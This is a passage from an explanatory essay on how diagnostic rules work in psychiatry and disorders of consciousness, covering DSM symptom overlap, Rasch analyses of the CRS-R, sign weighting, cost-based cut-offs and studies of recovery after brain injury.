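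The two analyses largely agree on the facts, and their conclusions can be reconciled. A doctor who knows the common combinations of symptoms will recognise many patients with depression, but a researcher looking for one biological cause must also account for patients with rarer combinations. In the four samples of Spiller and colleagues, between 21% and 67% of people fell outside the most common 1% of combinations, and the team warns that findings from typical clinical groups may not apply to them. Duek told Medical Xpress (2024) that studies in specialised clinics may therefore fail to generalise, and that this could contribute to psychiatry's difficulty in replicating results.

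Comparing patients with different diagnoses raises a more serious challenge. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* analyzed responses from 107,349 adults in eight countries to a 47-item online questionnaire. On average, two people with the same diagnosis differed on 40.5% of the items, or about 19, while two people with different diagnoses differed on 41.8%, less than one item more. The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about a person's symptoms as a whole from the diagnosis.

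That comparison is somewhat unfair to the DSM. A diagnosis of depression rests on nine signs, so we shouldn't expect it to predict most of the other items on a long questionnaire. The participants had also chosen to take the test, many perhaps because they were worried about their mental health. Those who met the criteria for any disorder had 20 significant symptoms on average, so the symptoms of people with different diagnoses were bound to overlap. Still, if the disorders were as separate as the DSM's chapters suggest, we would expect a gap of more than one percentage point.

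### Plans for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association has acknowledged some of these problems. In January 2026 it published five papers on the future of the manual, summarised in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (American Psychiatric Association, 2026). The committee proposes an assessment in four parts: the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, the diagnosis itself, and features such as anxiety that occur across many disorders. It also suggests renaming the manual the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. By May, *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (Psychiatric News, 2026) described the new name as settled. The next version is to be a "living document" online, but as of January the association had set no strict timeline (WBHM, 2026).

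In the paper on structure in *The Future of DSM*, Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026) propose letting doctors choose how specific a diagnosis to make. As Psychiatry at the Margins explains, a doctor with little information could record a broad category such as "psychosis" with a severity rating, and a doctor who knew more could specify the disorder. The committee thinks only a minority of patients have the classic form of one disorder, but it keeps categories because doctors have to choose among a limited number of actions, such as whether to prescribe a drug.

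The biological part would start out nearly empty because, apart from recent tests for Alzheimer's disease, the committee knows of no biomarker accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. Its candidates for depression include inflammation, which blood tests show is raised in about 27% of patients, and reduced activity in brain circuits for cognitive control, which occurs in about 25%. If measures like these prove useful, psychiatrists could use them to divide the present category by biology instead of by combinations of signs. Patients like C and D might then belong to the same group or to different ones.

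The announcement proposes no new threshold for depression or any other disorder. Psychiatry at the Margins argues that the next manual should state what evidence supports each threshold, and contrasts the DSM with the treatment of high blood pressure, where doctors choose the cut-off to reduce heart disease. It also reports that the association feared a public backlash and so set the minimum for prolonged grief disorder at 12 months, longer than the research supported. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) argues more broadly that a new structure does not establish whether the diagnoses correspond to real diseases, and that psychiatrists should check each one against symptom patterns, genetics, the course of the illness and biological markers. Fried (2026) doubts that psychiatrists should look for one best system, since doctors, researchers and policymakers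 need classifications for different purposes.

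## When signs can be added up

A rule that requires five of nine signs treats them as interchangeable. Under the criteria for borderline personality disorder, for example, a chronic feeling of emptiness adds as much to the count as self-harm does. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the count measures, which depends on how the signs are related to the condition.

### Four things a count could measure

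The measles virus causes fever, a cough, red eyes and a rash. A doctor without a blood test infers the hidden cause from these effects, and each further effect makes the infection more probable. If signs are effects of one cause, a missing sign matters little, and doctors can replace one effect with another without changing what the count measures. Across the whole population, the signs should occur together, because the virus produces all of them. But among people equally ill with measles, those with a cough should be no more likely than the others to have red eyes. If they are more likely to, the two signs are partly the same piece of evidence.

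Signs can also make up a condition by definition. Multimorbidity means having two or more long-term illnesses, so someone with diabetes and arthritis has it, even if the two illnesses are uncorrelated. Taking arthritis off the list would change what the word means, and no study could show that the threshold should be three, because the choice depends on what doctors want the term for. "Minimally conscious" is partly a term of this kind. If it only describes behaviour, it applies by definition to anyone whose eyes follow the mirror, but if it also means that the patient is aware, the eye movement is only evidence that it applies.

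In a network, the signs cause one another. Insomnia leads to fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, and someone who keeps making mistakes at work may start to feel worthless and sleep even worse. *A Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (Borsboom, 2017) argues that many mental disorders consist of such loops, with no common cause. A count of signs then measures how much of the network is active, which may be a fair measure of how ill someone is. But the signs aren't interchangeable, since treating the insomnia might relieve the others while treating the last symptom in the chain might not. A network could also give a threshold some basis in nature. In the simulations in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* (Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016), rising stress pushed strongly connected networks abruptly from few symptoms to many.

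Finally, shared mechanisms can make signs occur together even when a condition has no single cause. Heart failure may begin with a heart attack, high blood pressure or a faulty valve. In each case, the weak heart causes the kidneys to retain salt and water, which leads to swollen ankles and breathlessness and strains the heart further. Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011), in *What Kinds of Things Are Psychiatric Disorders?*, propose that many mental disorders are clusters of this type. Counting signs is then a useful first guide to who has the condition, and doctors should revise that guide as they learn about the mechanisms. A sign counts only where those mechanisms produce it, so ankles that swell on a long flight are not evidence of heart failure. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, defend a related approach to developing tests for consciousness.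 They treat it as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature as gold does, so that researchers can improve their tests as they learn more about it.

Correlations between signs often cannot show which of these accounts is right. In *Three Representations of the Ising Model*, Kruis and Maris (2016) proved that three models can predict exactly the same data: one in which signs cause one another, one in which a hidden cause produces them, and one in which they jointly produce an effect. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as an experiment that treats only the insomnia.

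### The Rasch model

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a count could measure one thing. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch assumed that each person has a level θ, that each sign has a difficulty b on the same scale, and that only the difference between them matters:

P(sign present) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

The probability is 50% if the person's level equals the difficulty, 73% if the level is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. The model also assumes that signs are independent among people at the same level, as with the cough and the red eyes.

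If these assumptions hold, the number of items a patient passes is all one needs to estimate the patient's level. Take a patient who passes exactly one of two items, and let b₁ be the difficulty of the easy item and b₂ that of the hard one. The odds that the patient passed the easy item rather than the hard one are e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁). The patient's level, θ, cancels out, so knowing which item the patient passed adds no information about that level. Passing only the hard item counts no more than passing only the easy one. A patient who passed only the hard item also failed the easy one, and under the model that failure exactly offsets the extra credit for the hard item.

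The Rasch model is the simplest item-response model. A common extension gives each sign a second number, a, that measures how sharply its probability rises with the person's level, and replaces θ − b with a(θ − b). The best summary of the signs is then a sum in which each sign is weighted by its a. Another extension covers subscales with several steps, like those of the CRS-R, and gives each step its own difficulty.

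Researchers test the model by examining what remains of the scores after accounting for each person's level and each item's difficulty. *Rasch analyses of the Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology Self-Report*, a study of a depression questionnaire, accepts a scale as one-dimensional if the measured dimension explains more than 40% of the variation and no strong second pattern remains. It treats two items as sufficiently independent if what remains of their scores correlates below 0.4. These limits are lenient, so a scale can pass even if some of its signs overlap somewhat.

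### Rasch analyses of the CRS-R

La Porta, Caselli and colleagues (2013), in *Can we scientifically and reliably measure the level of consciousness*, examined 129 patients in Italy twice each and found that the six subscales fitted the Rasch model once they had corrected for the visual subscale, on which patients at the same overall level scored differently depending on the cause of their injury. This difference matters for diagnosis because fixation and pursuit are often the only sign a patient shows. Gerrard, Zafonte and Giacino (2014), in *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised*, analysed 180 patients with traumatic injuries from a drug trial. One dimension again fitted the data well, even when they required every subscale to reflect it equally strongly.

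La Porta and colleagues conclude that the resulting measure is reliable enough to diagnose individual patients. Its reliability of 0.896 means that about 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between patients. But a single patient's score still has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.63 standard deviations (1.96 × √(1 − 0.896)), so a patient near a cut-off could easily belong on the other side.

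If the CRS-R fits the model, a patient's total score contains everything the scale can show about their level on the dimension it measures. Patient A in the earlier example, who had 9 points and was vegetative, would then be at a higher level than patient B, who had 3 points and was minimally conscious, but the rule that one sign is enough puts them in the opposite order. The most likely explanation is that this dimension isn't awareness alone. A patient also needs hearing, sight and muscle control to score points, so someone who follows commands but cannot see loses up to five points without being any less aware.

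This conflict rarely arises in practice because patients with more points usually have a sign of awareness. In the records that Bodien and colleagues used to test cut-offs for the total, a randomly chosen patient with such a sign scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without one about 98% of the time. A model can therefore fit a whole group well and still mislead doctors about the unusual patients for whom the one-sign rule matters most.

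Weaver, Cogan and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the Hierarchy of Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Rating Scale Categories*, used the model to question the list of signs. The scale has 29 possible scores, including the zero on each subscale. They used data from 262 patients to calculate how hard each score was to reach, then compared the resulting order with the consensus criteria. Six scores were out of place. Four that count as vegetative were harder to reach than fixation, the easiest sign of minimal consciousness. They suggest that turning towards a sound should also count as a sign of minimal consciousness, and that consistent movement to command should count as a sign of emergence.

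The second suggestion is less odd than it sounds, since consistent movement to command requires eight correct responses out of eight and functional communication requires six out of six. The argument for the first is weaker. An item is difficult in this model if few patients pass it, but patients may fail because they are deaf or cannot turn their heads. Turning towards a sound could therefore be harder than fixation without requiring awareness. One could equally conclude that fixation is too easy and should be removed from the list.

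In *Advancing from Item-Level to Total Score-Based diagnosis*, Caselli, Pellicciari and colleagues propose changing the rule instead. They compared total scores with diagnoses based on single items in 727 examinations of 380 patients, and found that the totals missed many patients in the higher categories. They then gave each patient the highest category that at least two items supported. Against this new standard, a cut-off of 14 points identified "minimally conscious plus" with 97% accuracy, and a cut-off of 19 identified emergence with 99% accuracy.

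The better agreement does not show that the new diagnoses are more accurate. A standard that requires several high scores already resembles a total score, so total scores will match it better whether or not it is right. Requiring two signs would protect against a single scoring mistake, but 41% of the minimally conscious patients in Liège showed only one sign in the examination.

### Depression and symptoms that regroup

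The evidence that the signs of depression measure one thing is mixed. In *DSM Criteria for Major Depression*, Aggen, Neale and Kendler (2005) applied the Rasch model, and an extension of it that weights the signs, to data from twins. The nine signs, together with the required duration, formed a reasonably coherent single scale. But some signs distinguished levels of risk better than others, which counts against giving each the same weight. The models' scores also predicted later episodes better than the yes-or-no diagnosis did, presumably because someone with four signs differs less from someone with five than the diagnosis implies.

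In *Measuring Depression Over Time . . . or Not?*, Fried, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016) reached a less favourable result. They followed patients on four widely used rating scales and found that none of the scales measured a single dimension, and none measured the same thing before and after treatment. The two findings can both be right. In a general population, people with depression tend to have many of the signs and healthy people few, and this contrast alone makes the signs correlate. Among patients who are all depressed, the contrast is gone, so the differences between symptoms become visible. A count of signs may therefore be better at separating the ill from the well than at ranking people who are ill.

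In *Reconstructing Psychopathology*, Forbes, Baillie and colleagues (2025) examined whether the DSM lists the right signs together. They separated the manual's disorders into individual symptoms, asked 14,762 people about them online, and grouped the symptoms by how they occurred together. To guard against chance, they kept only groups that appeared under two statistical methods and in two separate parts of the sample. The symptoms of some DSM disorders stayed together as coherent syndromes, but those of others were scattered over several groups.

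If a disorder's symptoms are scattered in this way, a count of them combines several different things, and two patients with the same count may have little in common beyond how ill they are. The new groups also need testing, because people often give similar answers to similarly worded questions, which can create a group that reflects only the questionnaire. A group may also form because one symptom causes another, as when insomnia makes people tired, without any hidden condition behind both.

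### Does consciousness have levels?

Doctors often speak of a level of consciousness that rises from coma to full wakefulness, and a total score seems to measure it. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen rejected this picture in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). Their main argument, which *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024) reviews together with the replies, runs as follows:

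1. A person's overall state of consciousness can vary in several respects. One is the range of things the person can experience, and another is how far the person can use those experiences to act, reason or report.
2. A state can be higher than another in one respect and lower in a different one.
3. In that case neither state is more conscious than the other.
4. So states of consciousness do not form a single scale.

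Psychedelic drugs illustrate the second step. Bayne and Olivia Carter argued in 2018 that these drugs enrich perception and imagination but impair attention and the will, so there is no good answer to whether someone on LSD is more or less conscious than usual.

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen also object to the very idea of degrees of consciousness. To be conscious is to have a subjective point of view, and in their opinion nobody can have more of one than somebody else. Fazekas and Overgaard replied that awareness of a particular thing does come in degrees, since a faint or unstable glimpse of a face differs from a clear view. In *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (2016), Bayne, Hohwy and Owen answered that the quality of what the person perceives varies in such a case, but not whether the person is conscious.

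Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, thinks neither objection works. Health also has several dimensions. If one person has higher cholesterol and another has higher blood pressure, it may be unclear who is healthier, but a marathon runner is still healthier than someone dying of heart failure. Similarly, some states of consciousness may be comparable even if others aren't. How many are comparable depends on how many reasonable ways there are to combine the dimensions into one. Lee concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply it does. Integrated information theory, for example, equates the quantity of consciousness with one number. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, add that the phrase "more conscious" makes sense, against those who think it misuses the word. That makes the question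 of degrees meaningful, but it doesn't establish that consciousness has one scale.

Lee's reply shows that comparisons are sometimes possible, but it does not justify using the total score. Adding up the six subscales is only one of many ways to combine them, and nobody has shown that it is the right one. The total is a safe guide when one patient does at least as well as another on every subscale, because any sensible way of combining them then gives the same order. Patients A and B each do better than the other on at least one subscale, so this reason for trusting the total does not apply to them.

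The Rasch model's good fit does not refute Bayne, Hohwy and Owen either. Children's shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age, so they would fit one dimension well without being the same thing. The severity of a brain injury could link hearing, movement and awareness in the same way. In a questionnaire on epileptic seizures, déjà vu, hallucinations and the sense that someone else is present correlate well enough to form one subscale, but the 2024 review argues that this consistency cannot by itself show that a single property exists.

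An alternative is to report a profile of each patient's remaining abilities. According to the review, Sergent and colleagues developed an EEG protocol that does this with eight tasks, such as recognising one's own name. Combining the tasks also made it easier to distinguish vegetative from minimally conscious patients. The review cautions that some of these tasks may have nothing to do with experience.

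This dispute barely affects the one-sign rule. The rule is used to decide whether a patient is aware, so it requires no assumption about how much awareness there is or whether different kinds form one scale. It requires only that each sign be good evidence of awareness.

### When several signs are really one

Counting goes wrong most easily when signs overlap. The invented example assumed five independent signs, each with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. Suppose instead that three of them always occur together. The other two can't reach the threshold of three by themselves, so the rule gives a positive verdict exactly when those three are present, which makes it equivalent to a rule with a single sign.

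| Signs that always occur together | Sensitivity of 3-of-5 | Specificity of 3-of-5 | Missed, out of 500 with the condition | Wrongly included, out of 500 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.68 | 0.991 | 159 | 4 |
| two | 0.65 | 0.972 | 176 | 14 |
| three | 0.60 | 0.90 | 200 | 50 |

False alarms rise twelvefold, although each sign is as accurate as before. Multiplying the likelihood ratios would be an even larger mistake. Three independent signs multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, but three that always occur together multiply them by only 6.

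The remedy is to merge the overlapping signs. If the trio counts as one sign, three signs remain, and requiring two of them gives a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.972. The 2019 criteria for lupus similarly count only the highest-scoring sign in each domain.

Some items on the CRS-R overlap. In the manual by Giacino and colleagues, the trials with the cup and the comb count towards both following commands and recognising objects, an item on the visual subscale. A patient who looks at the named object in three of four trials gets 3 points for following a command and 5 for recognising objects. If the patient's eyes are open without stimulation, that adds 2 more, for a total of 10, the cut-off that Bodien and colleagues recommend for research. Yet all the evidence of awareness comes from the same four trials, which a patient could pass by luck.

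This overlap does no harm under the one-sign rule, because a second sign doesn't change the verdict. But it would defeat the purpose of requiring two signs, since one lucky run of glances would supply both. Communication overlaps with the other subscales differently, because the examiner tests it only if the patient has already followed a command, spoken intelligibly or communicated spontaneously. It therefore rarely provides the first sign of awareness. La Porta and Gerrard and their colleagues still found the subscales independent enough for their models, perhaps because object recognition is only one of five steps on the visual subscale.

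### Equal weights and fitted weights

Giving every sign one point often works surprisingly well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared equal weights with weights fitted statistically to earlier cases. One task was to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. Predictions from equal weights correlated 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for fitted weights applied to new cases.

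Fitted weights did worse because the program had data on only about a hundred students. In a small sample, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns that don't recur in the next group. Equal weights avoid this error because they aren't estimated from the sample. With more cases, this advantage can disappear. When a personality test was used to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients, with data on 861 people, fitted weights reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34.

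Equal weights therefore do best when few cases are available, when the researcher knows in which direction each sign points, and when the signs overlap little and are about equally informative. For independent signs, one can calculate how far that last condition fails. The ideal weight of a sign is

w = ln [ (sensitivity × specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity)) ]

Each sign in the invented example has a weight of ln 13.5, or about 2.6, so equal weights are exactly right. A sign with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.999 would have a weight of about 7.3, nearly three times as much. If following a command is that much more specific than the other signs, a plain count would discard most of the evidence that following a command provides.

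To fit weights, researchers need cases in which they already know the answer. For the 2019 lupus criteria, experts supplied the answers. They compared pairs of patients and judged which was more likely to have lupus, and a computer program turned these judgments into weights. The team adjusted the system on one group of patients and tested it on another, and experts had decided who had lupus in both groups. In the test group, the new criteria detected 96.1% of the patients with lupus, compared with 82.8% for the 1997 version of the older four-sign rule, which had the same specificity.

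The weights may not account for all of this improvement, because the team also changed the list of signs and added the antibody test as an entry condition. More importantly, weights obtained this way reproduce the experts' opinion, including any mistake the experts share. If researchers had fitted weights for awareness to the Belgian teams' unanimous verdicts, they would have trained the rule to classify the 18 disputed patients as vegetative.

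## What outcome data do for a diagnostic rule

Outcome data are later facts about the same patients, such as recovery, relapse or response to treatment. They can expose mistakes that all the experts share, because they don't depend on what anyone believed at the time of diagnosis. For example, a doctor who decides that an ankle is only sprained may learn otherwise when the patient comes back a month later, still unable to walk.

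### Five uses of outcomes

Outcome data help doctors estimate a rule's error rates, decide how much weight to give each sign, drop signs that add nothing, choose a cut-off, and notice when the rule has stopped working. To estimate error rates, they have to follow up everyone they applied the rule to. A hospital that rechecks only its positive diagnoses learns how many were false alarms, but not how many cases it missed.

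Cui and colleagues used the outcomes of their 227 Chinese patients to decide which signs to keep and how much weight to give each. They started with nine features recorded in the first month after injury, each associated with emergence from the minimally conscious state by six months. When they put all nine into one model, only four contributed independently: age, the cause of the injury, the score on a short coma scale, and the size of the P300, an electrical response of the brain to an unusual sound. The other five included swelling that pushes brain tissue out of place and a build-up of fluid in the brain. These five may overlap with the other features, or 227 patients may be too few to detect a small contribution.

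The outcome data also showed that the electrical measures added little. Given one patient who emerged and one who did not, the model ranked the first higher about 75% of the time using clinical features alone and 77% of the time with three electrical measures added, a difference that chance could explain. Correcting for testing the model on the same patients used to build it lowered the 77% to about 74%.

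A rule can also become outdated. EuroSCORE, introduced in 1999, predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery from features such as age and kidney function. In *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) applied it to newer patients. One version of the old model predicted that 7.6% would die, but only 3.9% did, probably because surgery and aftercare had improved. Without a record of deaths, surgeons could have kept telling patients that their risk was about twice as high as it really was.

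### Choosing a cut-off by its costs

Suppose a patient has a condition with probability p, and the doctor must decide whether to treat. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false positive), because the patient may not have the condition. Not treating has an expected cost of p × C(false negative). Treatment is the cheaper choice when

p > C(false positive) / [C(false positive) + C(false negative)]

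If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

This formula shows when an any-of rule makes sense. In the earlier example with five independent signs, a person with exactly one sign had a likelihood ratio of about 0.23. If half the people examined have the condition, the probability that this person has it is 19%. Treating this person, as an any-of rule requires, is justified only if missing a case is at least 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm (0.81 / 0.19). If only one person in ten has the condition, the probability after one sign is about 2.5%, and a miss would have to be about 38 times as bad.

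Outcome data alone can't determine how to weigh missed diagnoses against false ones. They may show how many people with untreated depression lose their jobs, but someone still has to decide how many unnecessary prescriptions are acceptable to prevent one such loss.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated, which means that among patients given a probability of 12%, about 12% have the condition. Suppose the threshold for treatment is 10%, which implies that a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If a model gives a group of patients 12% but only 4% have the condition, the doctor will treat them all. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.96 per patient, compared with 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 if none were treated. A model can make this error even if it ranks patients correctly, because tripling every probability doesn't change their order.

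Cui and colleagues could check their model's calibration because they knew after six months which patients had emerged. They divided the patients into eight groups by predicted probability, compared predictions with outcomes, and found no clear mismatch. They also compared using the model with treating everyone and treating nobody, at probability thresholds from 5% to 90%. Koch objects that nobody can check the calibration of probabilities of AI consciousness.

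### Outcomes and the boundaries of mental disorders

Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, whose group had wanted explicit criteria for psychiatry, also proposed a way to test them in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970). They called for five kinds of evidence: a clinical description, laboratory studies, criteria that exclude other disorders, follow-up studies and family studies. If follow-up shows that many patients with a diagnosis have another disorder that explains their original signs, the category was mixed. Robins and Guze also suspected a mixed category when outcomes differed greatly, such as full recovery in some patients and chronic illness in others, though they accepted that one illness can have a variable course.

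They applied this test to schizophrenia and concluded that patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. The difference in outcome alone is weak evidence, since some people recover from pneumonia in a week and others die of it. Family studies, which pointed to more mood disorders among the relatives of patients who recovered, are better evidence. Outcomes can also mislead when the rule selects for them. Feighner's criteria required six months of illness for schizophrenia, which excluded everyone who had recovered sooner and so made the average outlook of the remaining patients worse.

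Kendler and Gardner (1998), in *Boundaries of Major Depression*, tested whether the five-symptom threshold for major depression marks a real boundary. If it does, outcomes should differ more between people with four and five symptoms than between people with three and four. They interviewed twins from a population register and looked at whether the same person later had another episode and whether the other twin had major depression. They found little support for a boundary at five symptoms, at two weeks' duration or at the required level of impairment. Milder and shorter episodes also predicted both outcomes. They concluded that major depression may be a convention that divides a continuum.

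A difference in outcome between two diagnoses doesn't show that there is a natural boundary between them, because risk can rise gradually with the number of symptoms. Suppose the risk of another episode is 20% for people with three symptoms, 25% for those with four, 30% for those with five and 35% for those with six. Wherever one puts the cut-off, the people above it will do worse on average than those below it. The difference may still justify treating the two groups differently, as doctors do with high and normal blood pressure.

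In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) call a diagnosis valid if few patients fall between it and neighbouring conditions, or if researchers have found a distinct biological abnormality behind it. They call it useful if it provides information about prognosis, treatment or causes. In their view, many psychiatric diagnoses are useful but few have been shown to be valid. By this standard, most follow-up studies provide evidence of usefulness.

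### Recovery from the vegetative and minimally conscious states

*Predicting outcome in disorders of consciousness* (Pavlov, Spiegelsberger and Kotchoubey, 2024) pooled individual data on 3,290 patients from 127 articles to compare recovery from the two states. Smaller studies found a similar gap between the two diagnoses. Boltzmann and colleagues followed patients in Germany to the end of early rehabilitation. *Prognosis of patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness after brain injury* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed patients in Hangzhou for up to four years, starting one month after injury.

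| Study | Emerged after a vegetative diagnosis | Emerged after a minimally conscious diagnosis | Patients left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov and colleagues | 415 of 1,978 (21%) | 766 of 1,312 (58%) | those who died |
| Boltzmann and colleagues | 34 of 92 (37%), including some in a coma | 65 of 88 (74%) | those who did not complete treatment |
| Dong and colleagues | 20 of 66 (30%) | 54 of 76 (71%) | those who died |

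Pavlov and colleagues describe these patients as having "regained consciousness", but counted only patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state. A vegetative patient whose only improvement was starting to follow objects with their eyes counted as not recovered.

The gap also depends on how deaths are counted. Of the 93 patients in Hangzhou who were vegetative at one month, 27 died. If they count as not having recovered, the share who emerged falls from 30% to 22%. Survivors who were still vegetative at two months were less likely to emerge, and only 7 of 53 (13%) did.

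In Pavlov and colleagues' data, 37% of the patients observed within a year of injury emerged, as did 34% of those observed between one and five years after it. They dispute doctors' long-held assumption that patients rarely recover after the first year. *Long-term outcomes of prolonged disorders of consciousness* (Driessen, Utens and colleagues, 2026) followed 129 patients in the Netherlands, with an average age of 38, who had received intensive rehabilitation. During rehabilitation 43% regained consciousness, and another 19% did so within two years.

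The distinction between "minus" and "plus" predicts recovery less well. Pavlov and colleagues found that the two groups recovered at nearly the same rate once they took follow-up time into account (a ratio of 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.3). In the pooled data, 54% of "minus" patients and 70% of "plus" patients emerged, but researchers had followed the "plus" patients for a median of 362 days and the "minus" patients for only 180. Pavlov and colleagues conclude that the distinction is either spurious or has no bearing on the course of the condition. If it is real but has no bearing on the course, there is still a reason to keep it, because relatives and nurses will want to know whether a patient understands words.

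### Recovery after a brain response to commands

In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury*, Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019) tested 104 patients in one intensive care unit who did not respond to spoken commands. At a median of four days after injury, EEG detected a response to commands to move a hand in 16 of them. Before leaving hospital, 8 of these 16 visibly followed commands, compared with 23 of the other 88. A year later, 7 of the 16 (44%) could function independently for at least eight hours, compared with 12 of the 84 others whose outcome was known (14%). The odds ratio was 4.6, but its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.2 to 17.1.

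*Cognitive-motor dissociation and time to functional recovery* (Egbebike, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported on 193 patients, of whom 27 had cognitive motor dissociation. After adjustment for other predictors, these 27 reached a good recovery at 5.6 times the rate of the others (95% interval 2.5 to 12.5). According to Inside Precision Medicine's *Covert brain activity predicts recovery after acute brain injury*, 41% of the 27 recovered this well within a year. Of all 193 patients, 28 did, so the figure for the others was about one in ten. The study is not a fully independent confirmation of the 2019 study, because Claassen's group ran both and the first 100 patients were probably largely the same.

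Other evidence is thinner. *Detecting cognitive motor dissociation by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (2025) reports that 3 of 7 patients with cognitive motor dissociation had a good outcome after six months, compared with 1 of 32 without it. In another small group of patients with acute traumatic injuries, early brain responses were not associated with outcomes at six months. The review *Exploring the Significance of Cognitive Motor Dissociation on Patient Outcome* concludes that an early response often predicts a better outcome, but that research is still limited.

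In the 2019 study, 12 of the 19 patients with a good outcome had shown no brain response, so a doctor who gave up on everyone with a negative test would have given up on most of those who later did well.

### Does recovery show that a patient was aware earlier?

Patients often recover well from a short coma, but nobody concludes from this that they were aware during it. Recovery shows that the brain had the potential for awareness, but the patient may have become aware only later. Nor does a failure to recover show that a patient was unaware, since a patient may follow commands for years without emerging from the minimally conscious state.

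Treating recovery as the reference standard for awareness leads to absurd results. In Pavlov and colleagues' data, 766 of the 1,181 patients who emerged had been called minimally conscious, which would give that diagnosis a sensitivity of 65%. Of the 2,109 who did not emerge, 1,563 had been called vegetative, which would give a specificity of 74%. The other 546 had been called minimally conscious and would count as false positives, even though some of them had squeezed a hand on request.

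Several features that predict recovery have nothing to do with awareness at the time. Patients with traumatic injuries emerged at more than twice the rate of those whose brains had been deprived of oxygen, and men did somewhat better than women. The communication subscale of the CRS-R did not reliably predict recovery, perhaps because nearly all the patients scored 0 or 1 on it. A diagnostic rule that kept only the features that predict recovery might therefore include the cause of the injury but leave out intentional communication, one of the best signs of awareness.

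The same problem affects turning towards a sound. Pavlov and colleagues found that patients who did this were more likely to recover than those with lower scores on the auditory subscale, and they take this as indirect support for counting it as a sign of minimal consciousness. Recovery is better evidence than the item's difficulty, which Weaver and colleagues had used. But turning towards a sound could also mean that the pathways from the ear to the brainstem had survived, which may predict recovery even if the patient was not aware at the time.

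Pavlov and colleagues go further and infer from the difference in recovery that the vegetative and minimally conscious states are natural kinds. This doesn't follow. As with the invented figures for depression, if patients simply ranged from more to less severely injured, any line between them would produce a difference in recovery. Researchers could learn more from Kendler and Gardner's test, by checking whether the chance of recovery jumps when a patient gains the first sign of awareness or only rises as it does with every other point on the scale.

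Recovery data provide some support for the brain tests. In the 2019 study, 7 of the 19 patients with good outcomes were among the 16 whose EEG showed a response. If the EEG results had been pure noise, that group would have included at least 7 of the good outcomes only about 1% of the time. So the test probably detected something real about these patients. That might be awareness, or a less damaged brain that produces more regular rhythms and also recovers more often.

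Treatment decisions can distort even this evidence. *When, How, and to What Extent Are Individuals with Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome* (2020) warns that patients with a worse diagnosis may receive less treatment, which would make the diagnosis a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the Dutch cohort, 26% of patients died, mostly after a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a test is worthless, and 30% of patients would recover with full treatment and none without it, whatever their result. Doctors who trust the test continue treatment for 90 of 100 patients with a positive result but only 50 of 100 with a negative one. On average, 27 patients in the first group and 15 in the second will recover, so the test will seem to predict recovery.

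Researchers can leave out the patients whose treatment stopped. In the example, this leaves 27 of 90 and 15 of 50 recovering, or 30% in both groups, so the test no longer seems to predict recovery. But this works only if doctors withdraw treatment without regard to a patient's prospects. If they correctly pick out the patients who would not have recovered anyway, 30 of the remaining 50 in the negative group will recover, and a negative result on the worthless test will seem to predict a better outcome, the opposite of what the doctors believed. Egbebike and colleagues counted patients until the day life support ended, which assumes that patients taken off it would otherwise have done as well as similar patients who stayed on it.

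How a study treats patients who died can also change which features seem to predict recovery. Pavlov and colleagues found no consistent effect of age when they left these patients out. When they counted them as failures to recover, younger patients did better in some analyses. Older patients died more often, and Pavlov and colleagues suspect that doctors were quicker to judge treatment futile for them.

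### Considered unresponsive for 20 years

A patient's later behaviour is sometimes better evidence of their earlier state than recovery alone. Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues (2018), in *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years*, describe a man who suffered a severe head injury in a car accident in 1992. Six weeks later, a nurse reported that he had moved his right hand on command. Doctors kept the diagnosis, and nobody reported such a movement again. At nine months he opened his eyes but showed no reproducible response to commands, and doctors declared his condition irreversible. He moved to a nursing home, where the staff recorded no attempt at stimulation or rehabilitation.

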